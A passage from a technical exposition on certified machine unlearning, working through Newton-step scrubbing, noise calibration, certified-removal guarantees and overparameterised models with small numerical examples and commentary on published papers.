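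The exponent of B in the best covariance depends on the shape of the error. If errors are larger where the loss is flatter, with Σ_h = cB⁻¹ for some constant c, the best covariance is √(λc) B⁻¹. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, use a covariance of this form for networks, with the Fisher information matrix in place of B. They present it as the same noise model as before, although it is optimal for a different kind of error. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) also scales its noise by an inverse matrix, to suit the geometry of second-order methods.

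### The trade-off for a single weight

In the four-number example, the retained loss has curvature B = 3. Suppose λ = 3 and the error has variance 0.01, so the step typically misses by about 0.1. The best noise variance is then √(3 × 0.01/3) = 0.1. The noise is typically about 0.3, which is about three times the error it hides.

| Noise variance | Rise in retained loss | Divergence bound (nats) | Rise in loss + 3 × divergence |
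|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.5 | 1.515 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.005 | 1.515 |

At 0.05 nats, if scrubbing and noisy retraining are equally likely beforehand, an attacker who guesses which one produced the weight is right at most 58% of the time.

The rise in loss times the divergence is 0.0075 here, whatever the noise variance. Changing λ can therefore lower one only by raising the other, and a divergence ten times smaller means a rise in loss ten times larger. To lower both, the owner has to reduce the error. If the owner skipped the Newton step and left the weight at 4, the error would be 2, and reaching 0.05 nats would take noise with variance 40. That noise would raise the retained loss by 60, on top of the increase of 6 from staying at 4. *Forgetting Outside the Box* gives the same reason for taking a step before adding noise to a network.

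Optimal noise does not guarantee a small divergence either. The contributions of independent directions add up, so a model with a million weights like this one would have a bound of 50,000 nats even if every weight received the noise that Proposition 4 prescribes.

### Flat directions

Now suppose the curvature is 0.0003 instead of 3. The best noise variance rises from 0.1 to 10, but the expected loss rises by only 0.0015 and the divergence is 0.0005 nats. The owner can add this much noise because the retained loss hardly depends on this weight.

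As the curvature approaches zero, the prescribed variance grows without limit. At zero curvature, there is no best noise level, because more noise always lowers the divergence and never raises the loss. If the curvature is negative, the quadratic formula predicts that noise improves the model.

A real loss is unlikely to stay flat over such distances. Suppose it also contains a small fourth-order term, 0.01 times the fourth power of the displacement. In the steep direction, where the noise variance is 0.1, this adds a negligible 0.0003 to the expected loss. In the flat direction, where the variance is 10, it adds 3, about 2,000 times the increase under the quadratic formula. The locally quadratic assumption is therefore least reliable where the formula gives the most noise. A direction that is flat for the retained examples may still matter for new inputs.

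### How far the optimality goes

Proposition 4 chooses only among Gaussian noises, and other noises can do better. Alghamdi and colleagues looked for the noise of a given variance that minimises the largest divergence over all shifts up to a fixed size. They found a spiky distribution, which they named the cactus, that did better than Gaussian noise at every variance they tried. Their problem limits the largest shift, whereas Proposition 4 averages over errors, so the result doesn't carry over directly. The advantage is also small when the noise is large compared with the shift. According to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025), Gaussian noise is optimal in the limit of very small shifts if the cost is quadratic, so considering only Gaussian noise probably makes little difference.

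The error covariance is a bigger problem. Measuring Σ_h would mean retraining with several seeds, which scrubbing is supposed to avoid. In practice, Golatkar and colleagues treat λσ_h² as a constant to tune. If the true error variance in the example were 0.04 rather than 0.01, noise of variance 0.1 would leave a bound of 0.2 nats instead of 0.05, and inspecting the scrubbed model would not reveal the difference. The assumption that the error is normal matters less, since the proof uses only the mean squared error. If the Hessian is always 10% too high, the error is always 0.18, and the formula still works with 0.18² in place of the variance.

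The proof also uses the same noise covariance for both models. This is natural for a quadratic loss, because B is the same everywhere. In a network, the curvature differs between the scrubbed and retrained weights, so noise based on it differs too. If the noise variances are 0.1 and 0.11, the mismatch adds about 0.002 nats per weight, or roughly 2,200 nats for a million weights.

Although the proposition refers to the Forgetting Lagrangian, its proof minimises the version that contains the seed-by-seed bound. In the two-seed example, the errors are −1 and 1 and the true divergence is already zero, so it is best to add no noise. With B = λ = 3, however, Proposition 4 gives a noise variance of 1, which raises the retained loss by 1.5 with no benefit against an attacker who does not know the seed.

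Lastly, the bound is an average over seeds and over draws of the noise. A seed with an error of 0.3 has a divergence of 0.45 nats, nine times the average in the example. Even with an error of exactly 0.1, the evidence varies from one release to the next. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, use the fact that the log-likelihood ratio between two Gaussians with the same covariance is itself normal. Here its mean is 0.05 and its variance 0.1, so about 8% of releases give the attacker more than 0.5 nats of evidence. Alghamdi and colleagues justify minimising the average because their mechanisms run thousands of times, so the total evidence settles near its mean, but this reasoning doesn't apply to an owner who deletes data once.

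Certified removal instead requires enough noise to cover the largest possible error. The probability of any outcome under scrubbing must be at most e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus δ, and the same must hold in reverse (ε here is a privacy parameter, not the seed). If no error can exceed 0.3, a noise variance of about 8.5 meets the sufficient condition of Heinzler and colleagues for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. That variance raises the retained loss by about 12.7, compared with 0.15 under Proposition 4. The proposition assumes a normally distributed error, which has no largest value, so this assumption cannot provide such a limit. Kuang and Xia replace the known covariance with proven bounds on the Newton step's error, and find Gaussian noise that is minimax for repeated deletions.

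## Theorems for convex losses that are not quadratic

The loss in logistic regression is convex but not quadratic. Its curvature varies with the weights, so a Newton step generally doesn't land exactly on the retrained weights. Several groups have proved bounds on this error and worked out how much noise will hide it.

### How far one Newton step misses

Suppose a one-weight logistic model predicts whether a coin lands heads. The weight w is the log-odds of heads, so the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Training on three heads and one tail gives w = log 3 = 1.0986, a probability of 0.75. The model's owner then has to delete one of the heads. Retraining on the remaining two heads and one tail would give w = log 2 = 0.6931.

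At the trained weight, the retained gradient is 3 × 0.75 − 2 = 0.25 and the curvature is 3 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.5625, so the Newton step lowers the weight by 0.4444, to 0.6542. This overshoots the new minimum by 0.039 because the curvature rises along the way, reaching 0.667 at the minimum. Recalculating the gradient and curvature and taking a second step gives 0.6929.

The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Let B be the retained Hessian at the trained weights w, and let v be the Newton step, so that Bv = −∇L_Dr(w). Adding up the changes in the gradient along the step gives

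∇L_Dr(w + v) = ∇L_Dr(w) + ∫₀¹ H(w + sv) v ds = ∫₀¹ [H(w + sv) − B] v ds,

where H is the retained Hessian at each point on the way. The result is the gradient residual, the slope that remains after the step. For a quadratic loss, H equals B everywhere, so the residual is zero.

If the Hessian changes by at most κ per unit of distance, the bracket is at most κs‖v‖ and the residual is at most ½κ‖v‖². If the loss is also strongly convex, with curvature at least μ > 0 in every direction, a point with gradient g is at most ‖g‖/μ from the minimum, so the step misses the minimum by at most κ‖v‖²/(2μ).

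The last ingredient is the length of the step. Take the loss as an average over examples, with n examples in training and m deleted, and let no example's gradient exceed G. The gradients cancel at the trained minimum, so the retained gradient is at most mG/(n − m) and the step is at most mG/(μ(n − m)) long. The miss is therefore at most

κG²m² / (2μ³(n − m)²).

If the owner deletes no more than half the examples, this is at most 2κG²m²/(μ³n²), the bound that Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues prove in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021).

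The coin example follows this pattern closely. With 30 heads and 10 tails, the step for one deleted head has an error of 0.00029. With 300 heads and 100 tails, the error is 0.0000028, about a hundred times smaller. Deleting ten heads from the larger set raises the error back to 0.00029.

### Certified removal

The example of the revealing coefficient, which Kuang and Xia recall, comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Each record in it has a feature of its own, and record i has the outcome i. Suppose training penalises large weights, and the penalty has curvature 9. The third weight is then 0.3 with its record and 0 without it. The influence function lowers the weight to 0.03, which removes 90% of it but still reveals the record. (The Newton step gives exactly 0, since this loss is quadratic.)

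Guo and colleagues therefore require certified removal, which means that the probability of any outcome after scrubbing must be within a factor of e^ε of its probability after retraining, apart from an allowance of δ. The strict version, ε-certified removal, sets δ = 0. Both versions must hold for every training set and every deleted example. Under the strict version with ε = 0.1, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

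The criterion comes from differential privacy, a standard for training under which no single record changes the distribution of the model by much. A differentially private model therefore needs no scrubbing. Such training usually reduces accuracy a lot, but certified removal doesn't require it. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest stored example, is not differentially private, but its owner can remove a record perfectly by erasing it.

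Golatkar and colleagues add noise after the Newton step, whereas Guo and colleagues add it before training, as a random linear term bᵀw in the loss. At the exact minimum for the retained data, ∇L_Dr(w) = −b, so each draw of b corresponds to one model. If the Newton step leaves a residual u, the scrubbed model satisfies ∇L_Dr(w) = −(b − u), so it is exactly the model that retraining would have produced from the draw b − u. An attacker learns little from it if b and b − u are almost equally likely draws.

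If the residual's norm is at most r, drawing b with density proportional to exp(−(ε/r)‖b‖) gives ε-certified removal, because shifting b by a distance of at most r changes its log density by at most ε. Drawing b from a Gaussian with standard deviation cr/ε gives the weaker (ε, δ) guarantee, with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For least squares, r is zero, so the guarantee holds with ε = 0 and no noise.

For logistic regression with feature vectors no longer than 1, Guo and colleagues prove that r is at most 1/(a²(n − 1)), where a is the curvature that the penalty adds per example. With 10,001 examples and a = 0.01, this bound is 1. Hiding one worst-case deletion at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The model's owner calculates a second bound from the data and the step. When Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the second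 bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the first, and the true residual was lower still. The digits whose deletion changed the weights most were oddly shaped, so deleting outliers uses up more of the noise's protection.

Residuals accumulate, so after T separate deletions the worst-case bound is T times as large. For a batch of m points deleted together, it grows roughly as m², because the owner calculates the Hessian only once. The owner keeps a running total and retrains when the total exceeds what b can hide. Guo and colleagues tested this by classifying photographs of scenes with a linear model, using features from a network that others had trained on public images. The certificate covers only the linear model. They could make more than 10,000 deletions before retraining if they accepted a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, against 124 seconds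 to retrain the linear model.

### How many records an owner can delete

Noise in the training loss lowers accuracy even if nobody asks for a deletion. Sekhari and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise only after the Newton step. Their procedure stores the Hessian and needs none of the retained data.

They also ask how many deletions a model can take before it predicts badly on new data. Their deletion capacity is the largest number m for which the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible, even if the requests are the most damaging ones. For convex losses with bounded gradients and a smoothly changing Hessian, they prove a capacity of at least order

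n√ε / (d log(1/δ))^(1/4),

where d is the number of weights. Methods that use only differential privacy, and ignore which records people want deleted, reach about n/√d.

The difference comes from how much the noise has to hide. Under differential privacy, it must hide the whole effect of m records on the weights, which is of order m/n. After a Newton step, it must hide only the remaining error, which is of order m²/n². Noise in d weights has a total length of about √d times its size in each weight. To keep that length below a constant, √d × m/n must stay small in the first case and √d × m²/n² in the second, which limits m to about n/√d and n/d^(1/4), respectively. With a million examples and 10,000 weights, and ignoring the other factors, this allows 10,000 deletions under differential privacy and 100,000 with a Newton step.

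Even exact retraining can delete only a limited amount of data and stay accurate, because the people who ask for deletion may all resemble each other. If a fair coin gives 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and the owner must delete 100 of the heads, the retrained estimate is 44.4%. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some losses no procedure can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data and stay accurate. They leave open whether n/d^(1/4) is the best possible rate for methods that look at the deleted records. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closes the gap between the upper and lower bounds for methods that rely on differential privacy alone. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) allows penalties with kinks, which are common in practice.

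### When the number of weights grows with the data

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* that μ, which is cubed in the bound, does not stay constant if the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. If feature vectors have length about 1, then n examples spread their curvature over roughly n directions, and the average loss has a curvature of only about 1/n in each. Substituting μ = 1/n makes the bound of order m²n, which grows with the amount of data. The step itself is not as inaccurate as this suggests. For squared error, it remains exact with any number of weights, because κ is zero.

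Zou and colleagues replace the worst-case bound with one that holds for most random datasets. Up to logarithmic factors, one step misses by at most m^(3/2)/√n, and two steps miss by at most m³/n. In their simulated logistic regressions with a single deletion, the miss after one step did shrink like 1/√n.

They then add noise b with density proportional to exp(−(ε/r)‖b‖), where r now bounds the error in the weights. In d dimensions this noise has length about dr/ε. A new example's feature vector is nearly perpendicular to the noise, so the model's prediction changes by only about 1/√d of that length, or r√d/ε. With r = 1/√n and d close to n, the change is about 1/ε, and more data does not reduce it. After a second step, r is at most about 1/n, so the change shrinks to at most about 1/(ε√n).

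Zou and colleagues prove that two Newton steps are enough to remove one record. They also conclude that one step is too few, but this conclusion rests on this scaling argument and on simulations, both for this particular noise. Larger deletions can need more steps. For example, their formula gives three steps if m grows like n^0.2. The theory covers m only up to n^(1/3).

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same Newton step. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/ε to each weight. The noise vector has length about √d r/ε, so it changes a prediction by about r/ε, which is 1/(ε√n) after one step. One step is therefore enough for accuracy if m grows more slowly than n^(1/4).

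The difference comes from the criterion. Under Gaussian certifiability, telling a scrubbed model from a retrained one must be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean ε, both with variance 1. With ε = 0.5 and both models equally likely beforehand, the best attacker is right about 60% of the time. ε-certified removal limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for every outcome, however rare. Gaussian noise can't meet this limit at any variance, because the ratio grows without bound in the tails.

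The noise used by Zou and colleagues satisfies the Gaussian criterion, but most of its length guards against an unlikely case. An attacker gets the full ε nats of evidence from a release only if the noise happens to point along the miss. Two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the evidence is usually closer to ε/√d. With 10,000 weights and ε = 1, that is about 0.01 nats, and the noise is about 100 times longer than the criterion requires.

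Pandey and colleagues call the older criterion suboptimal. It is also stricter, and an owner who worries about very rare but very revealing outcomes might reasonably take the second step. Allowing any fixed δ above zero would also permit Gaussian noise with a standard deviation that does not depend on d.

Pandey and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with equal numbers of weights and examples, from 500 to 5,000, and scrubbed them using one step and ε = 0.75. The average gap in loss between the scrubbed and retrained models fell roughly as 1/√d with Gaussian noise and stayed flat with the other kind of noise. Both groups measure this gap instead of deletion capacity because even exact retraining does not approach the best possible loss in this setting. Their certificates hold for most datasets, whereas Guo and colleagues require theirs to hold for all.

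### Repeated deletions and adaptive requests

Deletion requests usually arrive over months, and the owner releases a new model after each one. If every release contains fresh noise, an attacker can average the releases to cancel much of the noise but not the misses. Kuang and Xia therefore certify the whole sequence of models under the Gaussian criterion. Each of their Newton steps covers all deletions so far and starts from the original trained weights, so the owner can reuse the stored derivatives.

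Suppose the owner deletes one record at a time, up to a cap of M. After t deletions the miss is at most about ct², where c is of order 1/n² up to logarithmic factors, but it changes by only about c(2t − 1) from the previous release. Noise drawn independently for each release has to hide the whole miss every time. Random-walk noise keeps the noise from the previous release and adds a little more, so the added noise only has to hide the change.

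The composition rule for Gaussian noise adds up the evidence. For each release, take the squared shift divided by the variance of the fresh noise. The sum must stay within a budget, say 1. Independent noise with the same variance each time then needs a variance of

c²(1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + M⁴) ≈ c²M⁵/5.

The random walk works best when the variance of each addition is proportional to the change it hides. The total variance by the last release is then the square of the summed changes, (cM²)² = c²M⁴. This is essentially the variance that a single release after M deletions would need. With M = 100, independent noise needs about 20 times as much.

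People may also choose their deletion requests after seeing earlier models. The deletions then depend on the noise, and scrubbing and retraining can lead to different sequences of requests. A guarantee for a fixed list of deletions doesn't cover this case. Kuang and Xia's certificate holds however people choose their requests, because their bounds hold simultaneously for every set of records up to the cap and the composition rule allows choices that depend on the past. If a request would exceed the cap, the owner retrains exactly.

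They tested this with a rule that chose which of two candidate records to delete based on the direction in which the latest model had moved. The random walk still produced models closer to the retrained model than independent noise did. The same was true for a model of credit-card default with 24,000 training records and 16 deletions, although those records were deleted in random order.

Kuang and Xia prove that these choices are minimax, meaning that they minimize the largest variance, when each request deletes one record and the noise is Gaussian with a covariance the owner fixes in advance. Independent noise is minimax if the owner knows only a bound on each miss, and the random walk is minimax if the owner knows only a bound on each change. If the owner knows both bounds, the random walk is minimax in the limit of large n. Noise that adapts to the deleted records can do better by a factor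 of order (log M)² on some datasets.

The saving affects how many records the owner can delete without losing accuracy. Kuang and Xia prove that the released models approach the retrained ones as n grows if M grows like n^γ, with γ below 1 for the random walk and below 4/5 for independent noise. In simulations with γ = 0.9, the errors fell with n for the random walk and rose overall for independent noise. The proofs assume a fixed number of weights, so they do not cover the case where the number of weights grows with n.

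### When Newton steps beat gradient steps

A large deletion can make Newton's method diverge even when the loss is convex. Suppose the coin data are 19 heads and one tail, which give a trained weight of w = 2.94, and the owner must delete 18 of the heads. Retraining on the remaining head and tail gives w = 0. The curvature at 2.94 is so low that the first Newton step overshoots to −6.53, which is farther from 0 than the starting point. The second step goes to about 336.

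In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, Doikov and Koloskova prevent this by adding to the Hessian a term proportional to the size of the current gradient, which shortens the steps far from the minimum. They measure how far a loss is from quadratic by the largest ratio of its third derivative to its second. This ratio is 0 for squared error and 1 for logistic loss.

With a squared penalty, the number of Newton steps proved sufficient is, up to a constant factor, the sum of two terms. The first is this ratio times √(γπ/μ), where γ is the fraction of data deleted, π measures the trained model's error on the deleted data, and μ is the strength of the penalty. The second is a logarithm that depends on the required accuracy and privacy. The bound for gradient descent is a similar logarithm times the largest curvature of the data relative to the penalty. If that relative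 curvature is 10,000, each logarithm is 7 and γπ/μ is 1, the bounds for logistic loss are roughly 8 Newton steps and 70,000 gradient steps.

The advantage is therefore greatest when the data are much steeper in some directions than the penalty and the owner wants an accurate result. It grows further when the penalty is flatter than a square near its minimum, because the number of gradient steps in the bound rises as a power of the required precision, while the number of Newton steps rises only logarithmically.

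Taking fewer steps may not save time, because a Newton step for a model with a million weights involves a matrix with a trillion entries, unless the owner approximates it. The comparison is with plain gradient descent, so it doesn't rule out a faster first-order method. The fast rate applies only to linear models.

### Assumptions that a deep network breaks

The losses of deep networks are generally not strongly convex, because they have directions that are flat or curve downward. The one-step bound has μ³ in its denominator, where μ is the minimum curvature, so lowering μ from 1 to 0.01 makes the bound a million times larger, and at zero there is no bound. In a convex model, a penalty can fix this. For example, if the owner deletes the only tail from three heads and one tail, the loss on the retained data keeps falling as w grows and has no minimum. Adding a small squared penalty gives it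 one. In a deep network, the penalty would have to outweigh the strongest downward curvature anywhere in the loss.

A network's loss also has many minima. Suppose the retained loss is ¼(w² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1, and the trained weight is 0.5. Gradient descent from 0.5 goes to 1. The curvature at 0.5 is negative, so the Newton step goes the other way and lands on −1, where the gradient residual is zero. A certificate based only on the residual would accept this model without any noise, although its weight is 2 away from the one gradient descent would reach.

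The third assumption is that the Hessian changes smoothly. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The slope of the loss jumps where a unit switches on, so no finite κ can bound the change there. Smooth units remove the jumps, but the weights of successive layers multiply each other, so the Hessian can change faster as the weights grow. A finite κ then exists only within a limited region, and the owner would have to prove that both the scrubbed and the retrained weights stay inside it. Guo and colleagues suggest a local analysis of this kind, to show that deleting a record does not move the model out of its current minimum, but they do not provide one. Later certificates for networks rely on changes to the architecture or the training instead.

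## Models with more parameters than training examples

The Newton step requires the inverse of B, so it can fail even for a linear model with two weights. B has no inverse when an unpenalised model has more weights than retained outputs, because the weights can then change in some direction without affecting any retained prediction.

### A linear model that the step leaves unchanged

Suppose a model predicts x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ and trains on squared error, starting at the weights (0.3, 0.7). The retained example has features (1, 0), the forgotten example has features (0, 1), and both have outcome 1. Each example affects only one weight, so training on both examples gives the weights (1, 1). Retraining from the same start on only the retained example moves the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0.7.

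The retained loss is ½(w₁ − 1)². Its Hessian has curvature 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so it has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the Hessian in directions with nonzero curvature and returns zero in the others. With it, the scrubbing step is zero because the retained gradient at (1, 1) is zero. The version of the step that uses only the forget set fails for the same reason. The "scrubbed" model still predicts the deleted outcome, 1, for the deleted features, whereas the retrained model would predict 0.7.

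No other formula could do better with the same information. If training had started at (0.3, 0.2), it would also have ended at (1, 1), but retraining would have ended at (1, 0.2), because retraining leaves the second weight at its starting value. Full training erases that value, so any formula that uses only the trained weights and the data must give the same answer for both starting points, and it is wrong for at least one.

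If training stops early, the weights still depend very slightly on their starting values. At t = 10 the second weight is 0.9999864, and running training backward recovers its starting value of 0.7. If the owner has rounded the weight to four decimal places, the backward run gives 1 instead.

### Loss gradients vanish when the model fits every example

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove that this failure affects a whole class of methods. They consider every procedure of the form

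S(w) = w − P_r∇L_Dr(w) + P_f∇L_Df(w) + ξ,

where P_r and P_f are any positive semidefinite matrices and ξ is random noise with mean zero. The Newton step, the influence function and a step of gradient ascent on the forget set all have this form. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns interpolation, where the model fits every training example exactly. If an exact fit minimises each example's loss, then S(w) = w + ξ, so the procedure only adds noise.

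In the proof, each example's loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and both gradient terms disappear. The theorem doesn't require the model to be a network or the loss to be non-convex.

Noise alone can hide the forgotten example, but it can also distort the model's predictions. In the two-weight model, the gap between 1 and 0.7 requires noise of variance 0.9 to reduce the divergence to 0.05 nats. Adding this noise only to the second weight does not raise the retained loss, which is flat in that weight, but the model's prediction for the features (0, 1) is then typically off by about 1.

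The theorem requires an exact fit, which many classifiers never reach. Under logistic loss, a model that gives the right label a probability of 0.999 still has a small gradient, which can be useful for scrubbing. If the second weight in the example had reached only 0.99, a gradient-ascent step of size 29 on the forgotten training example would return it to its starting value of 0.7. But the right step size depends on that starting value, and would be 79 if the weight had started at 0.2.

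*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that one ascent step of a carefully chosen size succeeds for linear models and two-layer networks if the training examples are nearly orthogonal. The step counts as successful if the resulting model approximately satisfies the KKT conditions for the retained data, which characterise solutions of constrained optimisation problems. This test is different from matching a model retrained from the same starting point.

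### Choosing the simplest model that fits the retained data

Many settings of the weights fit the retained data equally well, so Block and colleagues change the target to the setting that minimises a chosen measure of complexity, such as the length of the weight vector. In the example this is (1, 0), whatever the starting weights were.

This target differs from the retrained weights, (1, 0.7), but it equals the retrained model when training starts at zero. Gradient descent on a linear model moves the weights only along the feature vectors of its training examples, so from zero it finds the shortest weight vector that fits them. When training starts elsewhere, the target, like the Newton step after early stopping, satisfies the zero-divergence definition but does not reproduce the retrained model.

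To reach the target, Block and colleagues use gradients of the model's output instead of gradients of its loss. An output gradient measures how a prediction changes with the weights, and it generally does not vanish when the prediction is right. They look for a change Δ that minimises the complexity of w + Δ while satisfying

∇f(w, x_i)ᵀΔ = 0 for every retained input x_i.

To first order, such a change does not affect the model's predictions on the retained examples. In the example, the retained output gradient is (1, 0), so Δ can change only the second weight. The shortest weight vector that can result is (1, 0). The calculation does not use the forgotten example.

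The first-order condition and the result are both exact for linear models, but the condition can be badly wrong for networks with several layers, even if every layer is linear. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer, a and c, predicts a·c·x for input x, so a = c = 1 fits a retained example with input 1 and outcome 1. Raising a by 1 and lowering c by 1 satisfies the condition because the two first-order effects cancel, but the network then predicts 2 × 0 = 0 instead of 1.

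Block and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty that limits Δ. For linear networks, they freeze every layer except the first, which makes the output linear in the weights that are not frozen. They prove that this gives the smallest-norm overall linear predictor that fits the retained data. To minimise the norm of all the weights together instead, they use a further formula to spread that predictor over the layers so that each has the same norm.

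The guarantee is weaker for two-layer networks with a nonlinear activation. Here complexity is the number of active hidden units, and changing only the output layer yields a network that fits the n_r retained examples with at most n_r active units, though the true minimum may be lower. Block and colleagues also set the input weights of inactive units to zero, and conclude that the resulting network shows no trace of training on the larger dataset. This conclusion goes too far, because the active units keep the input weights they learned from all the data.

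Their practical algorithm alternates between shrinking the part of the weight vector that is orthogonal to a sample of retained output gradients and lowering the retained loss by gradient descent. In one test, they trained a small network on 50 points from a sine curve and 5 poisoned points with outcome 1.5, then tried to remove the influence of the poisoned points. They measured the largest gap between the network's output and the sine curve in each of 20 trials. After 1,000 passes, the median gap was 0.84 for their method, 1.58 for gradient descent on the retained data and about 1,700 for gradient ascent on the poisoned points. The next best method, gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, reached 1.29. Even the best result was far from the sine curve, since a network that always output zero would have a gap of 1.

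Another test used coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. Colour always identified the digit in the retained images but not in the forgotten ones, so the original model had to learn shapes. A model retrained on only the retained images would classify by colour, which is easier to learn. With 1% of the retained data and five passes, the new method produced a model that classified by colour with a median accuracy of 100%. The best competing method reached 90%, and gradient ascent alone stayed at 50%, which is chance. After ten passes, two competing methods also reached 100%, so the new method's advantage was mainly speed.

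In a harder test on photographs, every method lost accuracy on the retained task, although the new method offered the best trade-off. All these tests measure behaviour and don't compare the scrubbed weights with retrained ones.

### A formula for linearised networks

An owner who has kept the starting weights does not need to change the target. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar and colleagues use the starting weights to derive the exact move to the retrained model for a linearised network, which replaces the network's output by

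f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)(w − w₀).

Here w₀ denotes the starting weights, f₀(x) is the output at w₀, and ∇f₀(x) is its gradient there. The approximate output is linear in w, so squared error is a quadratic loss. The approximation is most plausible when training starts from a pre-trained network and moves the weights only a little.

Stack the output gradients of the retained examples as the rows of a matrix J_r and those of the forgotten examples as the rows of J_f. Write Y_r and Y_f for their outcomes. The loss gradient is always a weighted sum of output gradients, so retraining ends at w_r = w₀ + J_rᵀa for some vector a. To fit the retained outcomes, a must satisfy J_rJ_rᵀa = Y_r − f₀(D_r). With Θ_rr = J_rJ_rᵀ, the retrained weights are

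w_r = w₀ + J_rᵀΘ_rr⁻¹(Y_r − f₀(D_r)).

Θ_rr is part of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how much a weight change aimed at one output also changes another. The other parts are Θ_rf = J_rJ_fᵀ and Θ_ff = J_fJ_fᵀ. The derivation requires the whole kernel to be invertible, which means no output gradient is a linear combination of the others.

The trained and retrained models both fit the retained data, so the move between them must leave every retained output unchanged. Let

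P = I − J_rᵀΘ_rr⁻¹J_r.

Multiplying a vector by P removes the part that lies along the retained gradients. The move is a combination of all the output gradients and is orthogonal to the retained ones, so it has the form PJ_fᵀm for some vector m.

The outputs on the forget set determine m. The trained model outputs Y_f there. The retrained model outputs f₀(D_f) + Θ_rfᵀΘ_rr⁻¹(Y_r − f₀(D_r)), which is the starting output plus whatever the retained examples teach about the forgotten ones. The move must change the outputs by the difference,

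V = f₀(D_f) − Y_f + Θ_rfᵀΘ_rr⁻¹(Y_r − f₀(D_r)).

Moving by PJ_fᵀm changes them by (Θ_ff − Θ_rfᵀΘ_rr⁻¹Θ_rf)m. If M is the inverse of the matrix in brackets, then m = MV, and the scrubbing formula is

h(w) = w + PJ_fᵀMV.

In the two-weight example, the output gradients are the feature vectors, Θ_rf is zero and M is 1. The starting output for the forgotten example is 0.7 and its outcome is 1, so V = −0.3. The formula lowers the second weight by 0.3, giving the weights (1, 0.7), the same as retraining.

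The printed formula gives the first term of V as Y_f − f₀(D_f), which has the wrong sign. The formula therefore gives V = 0.3 and moves the weights to (1, 1.3), twice as far from the retrained weights as the original weights were. The preprint's proof starts from an expression for the trained weights that has the wrong sign, which reverses both terms of V. Its last line corrects the second term but not the first. Golatkar and colleagues repeat the error in the published supplement.

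Reversing the whole move would not fix the printed version. Suppose the forgotten example has features (1, 1) and outcome 2. Training still ends at (1, 1) and retraining at (1, 0.7). The starting output is now 1, and the retained example raises it by 0.7, so the correct V is 1 − 2 + 0.7 = −0.3. The printed V is 2 − 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, which has the wrong size as well as the wrong sign.

In a linear model, the owner could again calculate w_r directly from w₀, without using the trained weights. But the linear solution misses some of what a real network learns in training, so for a real network it makes more sense to calculate only the change in weights and add it to the trained weights.

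The calculation takes a lot of computation because Θ_rr has a row and a column for every output of every retained example. With a million images and 1,000 classes, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries. Golatkar and colleagues therefore tested the method on image networks fine-tuned on small datasets, such as one with 500 images.

### Weight decay makes the Hessian invertible

Another repair changes the training loss. Weight decay usually penalises the squared length of the weight vector, which pulls the weights towards zero. Golatkar and colleagues instead penalise the squared distance from the pre-trained weights. With strength μ, the penalty is

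½μ‖w − w₀‖².

The penalty adds μ to the curvature in every direction, so B becomes B + μI, whose smallest eigenvalue is at least μ. The retained loss then has one minimum. The penalty also depends on the parameters from which training started.

With μ = 0.01, full training in the two-weight example ends at about (0.993, 0.997), and retraining ends at (0.993, 0.7). For the second weight, the gradient of the penalised loss on the retained data is 0.01 × (0.997 − 0.7) = 0.00297. Dividing by the curvature, 0.01, gives a step of 0.297, which moves the weight from 0.997 to 0.7. The linearised formula gives the same answer if μ is also added to the diagonal of the kernel.

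The repair works only if the model was trained with the penalty. Many methods instead add a small number to the Hessian after training to make it invertible, which is called damping. At (1, 1) the unpenalised gradient is still zero, so the damped step is zero too.

Dividing by a small curvature also magnifies errors. If the gradient is off by 0.001, the second weight is off by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and ends up at 0.6 or 0.8, while the first weight moves by only about 0.001. Such an error could arise if training stopped slightly before convergence and the owner used the forget-set shortcut, which assumes the full gradient is zero. A curvature of 0.01 is realistic, since *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) describes 0.01 as a common value for the term added to the Hessian.

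Stronger decay reduces this sensitivity but worsens the model's fit. With μ = 0.1, which Golatkar and colleagues used for their image networks, the same gradient error moves the second weight by only 0.01, but training stops 0.027 short of the outcome instead of 0.003. With μ = 1, it stops 0.15 short.

Ordinary decay towards zero also gives a unique minimum, at about (0.99, 0) for the retained data when μ = 0.01. But retraining by gradient flow approaches this minimum slowly, taking until about t = 460 to reduce the second weight from 0.7 to 0.007. The Newton step reaches the minimum immediately, so it matches a retrained model only if retraining would have run that long.

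### The order of training stages

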